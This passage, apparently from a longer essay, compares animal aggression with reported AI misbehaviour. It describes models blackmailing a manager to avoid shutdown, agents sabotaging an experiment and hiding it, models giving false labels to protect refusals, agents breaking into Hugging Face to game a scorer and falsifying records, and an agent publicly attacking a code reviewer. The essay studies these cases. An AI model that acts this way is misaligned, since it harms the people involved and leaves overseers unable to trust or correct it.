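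Hunting and angry attack depend on partly different brain circuits, so natural selection could in principle strengthen one without strengthening the other. A species with a long ancestry of hunters could still be mild towards its own kind. This undermines an important step in the argument that aliens who evolved as hunters would become conquerors.

The two kinds of attack are not completely separate, since both use pathways through the same region of the midbrain. Áron Tulogdi and colleagues reported in 2010 that rats with abnormally low levels of a stress hormone attacked other rats with unusual violence, and that brain areas involved in hunting were active during these attacks. Cold violence towards one's own kind may therefore use some of the same brain systems as predation. If Wrangham's proactive aggression works like this in primates, a hunting past could make planned killing easier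 without making a species angrier.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of violence an animal is committing. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two encounters in Gabon in which a large party of chimpanzees attacked gorillas and killed an infant. The chimpanzees may have wanted to get meat, to drive off competitors for fruit, or both.

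### Clever animals that don't hunt

Several clever animals don't hunt, which also counts against the claim that hunting makes animals clever. Elephants eat grass, leaves, bark and fruit. Grey parrots, which passed tokens to a neighbor who could use them, eat mostly fruit, nuts and seeds.

Alex DeCasien and colleagues ran a broader test in 2017 using data on more than 140 primate species. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eating primates had brains about 25 percent larger than those of leaf-eaters. Once the researchers accounted for diet, measures of social life such as group size did not predict brain size. Fruit-eaters have to remember which trees bear fruit and when it ripens, whereas leaves can be found almost anywhere. Some fruit also takes effort to open.

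Two groups of researchers soon responded to this result. Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton also found links between brain size and diet, and little effect of group size, but their results changed when they used a different set of measurements, even for the same species. They concluded that such correlations are an unreliable way to decide what intelligence evolved for. Robin Dunbar and Susanne Shultz, who think that primates evolved large brains to manage social life, replied that fruit may simply supply the energy a large brain needs. A better diet would then have made large brains possible without being the reason they evolved.

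None of these explanations gives hunting the main role. But they concern differences among primates, few of which hunt much, so they can't rule out that hunting favored intelligence in wolves or dolphins. Brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence. Elephants and parrots are, however, counterexamples to the stronger claim that a clever species must have hunting ancestors.

Some intelligent plant-eaters are violent, though. In the 1990s, young male elephants in South Africa's Pilanesberg park killed more than 40 white rhinos. Managers had moved the elephants there as orphans, without any older bulls. Rob Slotow and colleagues reported in 2000 that the killing stopped after the park brought in six mature males, whose presence shortened the younger males' periods of heightened sexual aggression. The young elephants' behaviour changed with their company, while their intelligence and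 diet stayed the same.

### What intelligence adds to a fight

Large-scale killing doesn't require much intelligence. Neighboring ant colonies fight battles that kill thousands of ants, and no ant needs to understand why it is fighting.

But intelligence changes what a violent animal can do. John Mitani, who studied the Ngogo chimpanzees for decades, says in the Popular Science article *Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom* that 10 to 20 of them often join in a killing. They isolate a neighboring chimpanzee and beat it with their hands and feet, and he has seen a victim die in 12 to 14 minutes. Without weapons, they need overwhelming numbers to kill safely. A person with a rifle can kill alone in seconds, and a person with a missile can kill from another continent.

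Weapons can make war more destructive, but they also let the weak kill the strong. Wrangham thinks this is part of how human groups got rid of their bullies, and it can make everyday aggression riskier.

Intelligence also lets people write laws, keep records and pay police. Gómez and colleagues attribute states' low level of violence partly to governments' control over the legitimate use of force. Crowding does not seem to have caused the earlier violence, since population density was lower in the violent periods than in the calmer modern ones. Gómez and colleagues suggest that peace allowed populations to grow. The human brain can't have changed enough in the last 500 years to explain such a sharp fall in violence, so social organization is a much more likely explanation. Still, states differ from chiefdoms in wealth, medicine and record-keeping as well as government, and some inflicted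 violence abroad on the people they colonized.

The rate of violent death can fall while the number of deaths rises. In a band of 50 people, a rate of 10 percent means 5 violent deaths over the members' lifetimes. In a state of 50 million, a rate of 1 percent means 500,000. An average rate also doesn't show how deaths are distributed. Across 100 societies of equal size, the average is 1 percent if 1 person in 100 dies violently in each, and also if 99 societies are entirely peaceful and the other wipes itself out, but all 100 societies survive only in the first case. Nuclear weapons make the second case possible for a species whose ordinary murder rate is low.

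Animals also restrain one another. Older bulls restrained young elephants, and bonobo females band together against aggressive males. Human institutions can extend such restraint to millions of strangers, but they too depend on someone being able to enforce the rules, which is much harder between nuclear powers than within a state.

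## How artificial minds have behaved so far

Chimpanzees, elephants and people all inherited their temperaments from ancestors that competed for food, mates or territory. Language models have no such ancestors, so any harm they do to people must have another cause. A developer first trains a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people, and then trains it further to act as a helpful assistant. Many models now work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, so researchers can study what they do as well as what they write.

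### What is alien about a language model

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) separates several things people mean when they call language models alien. One is that their abilities are unlike ours. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls advanced AI an "alien mind" because the process that produces it is so unlike biology, and because its strengths and ours do not line up on a single scale. A model might also propose scientific ideas that human researchers were unlikely to think of but could understand. Its goals might differ from ours and still be easy to describe, like counting sand. Pierucci and colleagues are most interested in the stronger possibility that a model uses concepts for which people have no adequate equivalent.

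Pierucci and colleagues base their argument partly on numbers. If a network can be in N internal states, there are 2^N groups of states that a concept could refer to. Three states allow 8 groups, and 300 states allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could describe more than a tiny fraction of them. But they acknowledge that most of these groups are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does. Like Arbital's count of possible minds, the number is little evidence of which possibilities are real.

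Their point about method is more persuasive. Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for it inside the network, so they unsurprisingly find human concepts. To find an alien one, they would have to locate a recurring pattern of activity, show that changing it reliably changes the model's behavior, and still be unable to explain what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues propose this as future research and do not claim to have found such a concept.

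A separate dispute is whether a model's goals could be alien. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, using the Assistant is a little like talking to a character in a story that the network is writing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. The opposite view, called the "shoggoth" view after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is that the network has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant.

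If the character theory is right, the way developers train a language model gives us a reason to expect human motives in it, so attributing them is not simply projection. If the shoggoth theory is right, the Assistant's polite behavior is weak evidence about the underlying model.

### Blackmail in an invented office

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an agent works against the people it serves. The researchers invented the offices and emails used in the tests. In the best-known scenario, as The Decoder describes it, a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager called off the shutdown, though nobody had told it to do anything malicious.

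In a text-only version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 percent of the time. Fortune (2025) gives rates of 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, lists much lower rates of 12 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 percent for its o4-mini in adapted versions of the test.

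The scenario was plainly contrived. NDTV quotes Anthropic's explanation that an earlier version left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. An affair revealed in the inbox is the kind of detail a thriller plants for later use, and a network trained on thousands of thrillers may continue the plot. Still, the model could have accepted its replacement, which was the right choice.

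FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* adds that models blackmailed more often when they appeared to believe the situation was real. This counts against the idea that they were knowingly playing along with a test, but it is consistent with the thriller explanation, since characters in thrillers also believe their situation is real. Anthropic said the models were "generally not eager to cause harm" and did so when researchers closed off the ethical options. The high percentages therefore describe how models behaved under those constraints, and we can't use them to estimate how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone.

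Models often gave reasons for their behavior. In one version, the model had instructions to serve American interests. It wrote that a shutdown would end its ability to do so and that using the affair might count as blackmail, but decided to use the affair anyway. This reasoning almost exactly matches Bostrom's description of instrumental convergence. But a model may have been trained on arguments like Bostrom's, and its stated reasons may not be what caused its behavior.

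In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three ways Claude's training could have caused such behavior: Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned to expect of an AI from its original training text.

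Two results support this. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The blackmail rate also fell from 65 to 19 percent when the team trained models on documents about Claude's principles together with stories about admirable AIs, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

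Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent, but it fell to about 3 percent when the examples included more reasoning about why the misconduct was wrong.

By 2026 Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in these tests. Opus 4.5 is more capable than Opus 4, so greater ability did not lead to more blackmail. A low score may not carry over to other situations, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored near zero after training on close copies of the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike them.

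### Sabotage, false labels and fraud

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in newer models. In one invented scenario, a model works as a research assistant at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment because the experiment might remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. Ten other models never hid any interference in 200 runs in total, though many of them openly blocked or altered the experiment without permission.

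With only 20 runs per model, a model that never hid anything could still do so about 16 percent of the time, using the usual 95 percent margin of error. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, so it may suit Gemini's weaknesses better than those of other models. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output included a remark that it might be in a test.

Another experiment gives better evidence of purpose, because the researchers changed only one sentence. They asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions in cases where it had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with things like mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant." When the instructions warned that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6 percent of cases. When they said instead that the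 label "compliant" would count against a transcript, it gave the false label in 16.7 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4 and 3.3 percent. Models from other companies rarely gave false labels, but the refusals all came from a Claude model and involved values that Claude models tend to defend.

Some of this was confusion over what "compliant" meant. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave the false label only 6.7 percent of the time and mostly declined to give a label. But confusion alone can't explain why the answers changed with the consequences.

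Models also did harm by obeying. In a third scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the founder's investors.

Most of this behavior is hard to call hostile. The models that disobeyed usually did so to protect somebody, whether another AI, the targets of surveillance or the investors. This is still a concern, because an agent that deceives its supervisors for a cause it considers good may be mistaken.

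### How bad code led to hostile talk

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o produced openly hostile statements after they trained it on examples of computer code with security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment and later published the work in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, while the original rarely did. The retrained model also gave disturbing answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 percent for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity.

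*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control experiments that trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. So training on flawed code caused the effect only when the model learned to give such code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

The leading explanation is that training changes which character the model plays. Suppose a model starts with a 98 percent probability of playing a helpful assistant and a 2 percent probability of playing a malicious one. The helpful character would slip a security flaw into someone's code 1 percent of the time, and the malicious one 80 percent of the time. After a single example of flawed code, the probability of the malicious character rises to (0.02 × 0.8)/(0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 62 percent. If the user had asked for flawed code to teach a class, both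 characters would provide it equally often, and the probability would stay at 2 percent. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the example shows why the same code could have such different effects.

Evidence from inside the networks supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares their activity before and after this kind of training and identifies several patterns that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona". Anthropic found that the pattern for an "evil" character becomes active before the model begins its answer, so researchers can use it to predict which character will appear.

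*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival explanation, that narrow training weakens earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs in models that never had safety training. The two processes could still work together, and according to Nature Asia's English press release, it is unclear how the behavior spreads.

Instrumental reasoning explains these results poorly. A model gains nothing by announcing that it wants to enslave humanity, and a sensible scheming model would hide that wish. The model behaves much more like an actor playing a villain.

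### Stories about hostile machines

If models learn their characters from text, stories about evil AI could help make those models evil. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic as tracing Claude's blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. This conclusion is convenient for a developer because it puts some of the blame on other people's writing, so a controlled experiment is especially welcome.

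In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, changing only what the text contained about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text with most discussion of AI removed, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent nonhumans. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus a small share of artificial documents, about 1 percent, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

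They then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. The bad action always offered something useful to a schemer, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, and the team held back a second set to test whether the effects carried over.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, questions the documents covered | Bad choices, questions kept back |
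|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Mostly removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9 percent | 6 percent |

The way people write about AI affects how a model answers, and good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The extra bad examples made no difference on the questions the team had held back.

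A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the versions that scored 45 and 51 percent were close to chance. That is far from showing a settled wish to harm people. Removing most talk of AI still left a score of 31 percent, so stories about machines can't account for all the bad choices. Choosing between two written options is much easier to study than acting on one, but it is a weaker test of what an agent would do.

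Tice and colleagues next gave all four versions the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version with ordinary text. The version with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away when a model has already seen a lot of it. These results therefore support adding encouraging stories more strongly than they support avoiding frightening ones.

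### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a real attack, not a contrived scenario.

The best evidence about the motive is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they started looking for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway.

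METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers legitimately, and they wanted to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented one.

Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents bore Hugging Face any ill will. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, which looks like the indifference Wells's artilleryman described when he compared humans to ants. Although the distinction between hostility and indifference means little to the victim, it matters a great deal for preventing the next attack. An agent that hated Hugging Face would still be dangerous after someone fixed the test, whereas one that only wanted a passing score would no longer have a reason to attack.

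The agents also cooperated. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the others. They may have done this out of something like loyalty, or because they were all trying to fool the same scorer. Their consideration for one another did not extend to outsiders, which is also true of prairie voles and chimpanzees.

METR's reading warrants some caution because its investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning and had to use AI systems to read much of it. The agents had also been working on ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. But an agent that wanted to look innocent would be unlikely to have written so much about cheating.

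### Ordinary work and the developers' verdicts

Most of what these models do is routine work, such as answering questions and writing code, and they usually do it as the user wants. In *Claude Mythos*, a long review of that model's safety documents, the blogger thezvi judged the model highly aligned in everyday use, more honest than its predecessors and less prone to overeager mistakes. He added that people would give such a capable model more important work with less supervision, so its rarer failures could do more damage.

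Rare failures also add up. If a model handled 100 million tasks a day and did something seriously wrong in one out of every million, it would fail seriously 100 times a day, even though almost every user would find it perfectly reliable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists milder failures. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and it worked around restrictions on data that required payment or permission. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed earlier that year.

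Those earlier incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of security tests, which is a failure of caution rather than a sign of hostility.

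Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed. The report is useful but hardly impartial, since Anthropic is assessing its own product. It lists as one limit of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. This is also the weak point in Boudry's comparison of AI development to domestication, because breeders can select only for traits they observe, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

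### Telling the explanations apart

A language model may misbehave because it is imitating people and fictional machines, because it has worked out that doing harm would help with its task, or because its training rewarded the wrong thing or didn't cover the situation. A single incident could have all of these causes. At Hugging Face, for example, training may have made agents pursue a passing score too strongly, planning may have led them to the scorer, and human text may have taught them how to organize a conspiracy.

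The explanations do make different predictions about what happens when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Change | If the model imitates | If it reasons about means | If its training went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove schemers from the training text | Less misconduct | Little change | Little change |
| Offer a harmless way to reach the same goal | Misconduct may continue | Misconduct stops | Depends on what training rewarded |
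| Reward honest failure, in many kinds of situation | Some improvement | Little change if the goal stays the same | Much less misconduct |

Tice and colleagues tried the first change, and the fall from 45 to 31 percent suggests that imitation plays some part. The effect of Kutasov and colleagues' stories about admirable AIs is harder to interpret, because the stories could have worked by giving the model better characters to imitate or by filling a gap in its training.

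Two results bear on the second change, but they support different conclusions. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when its replacement was more capable and shared its values. An agent that cared only about its goals would have little reason to object, since the replacement could pursue them at least as well. Bostrom made a similar point about exact copies. The blackmail therefore looks more like an imitation of a creature that is afraid to die, unless the model doubted the emails' description of its replacement. In the labeling experiment, by contrast, Opus 4.8 almost stopped giving false labels once they no longer served its purpose. That looks like reasoning about how to achieve a purpose, even if the purpose came from its training.

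The Hugging Face attack suggests a test of the third change. Developers could train otherwise identical agents with a reward that gives full marks for reporting that a task is impossible, then give them impossible tasks. If these agents reported the problem and stopped, the original reward probably caused the attack. Developers should then give the same agents a different goal that a break-in would help them reach. If the agents broke in to reach it, better scoring would not be enough to prevent break-ins.

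Lynch and colleagues mention an incident outside the laboratory in which a volunteer rejected an agent's code for a public software project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. A single case like this is hard to judge, because people do the same out of wounded pride but also as a calculated way to get code accepted. If the agent had kept attacking him after the decision became impossible to reverse, that would have been evidence of an imitated grudge, whereas if it had stopped at once, calculation would be the better explanation.

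The clearest test of instrumental reasoning would use an agent that had never learned from human text. DQN was such an agent, but it could only play video games. The test would need a more capable successor with access to its own off switch. Being shut down would lower its score in some tasks but not in others. If it disabled the switch only when a shutdown would lower its score, that would suggest instrumental reasoning, since it could not have learned the behaviour from a story.
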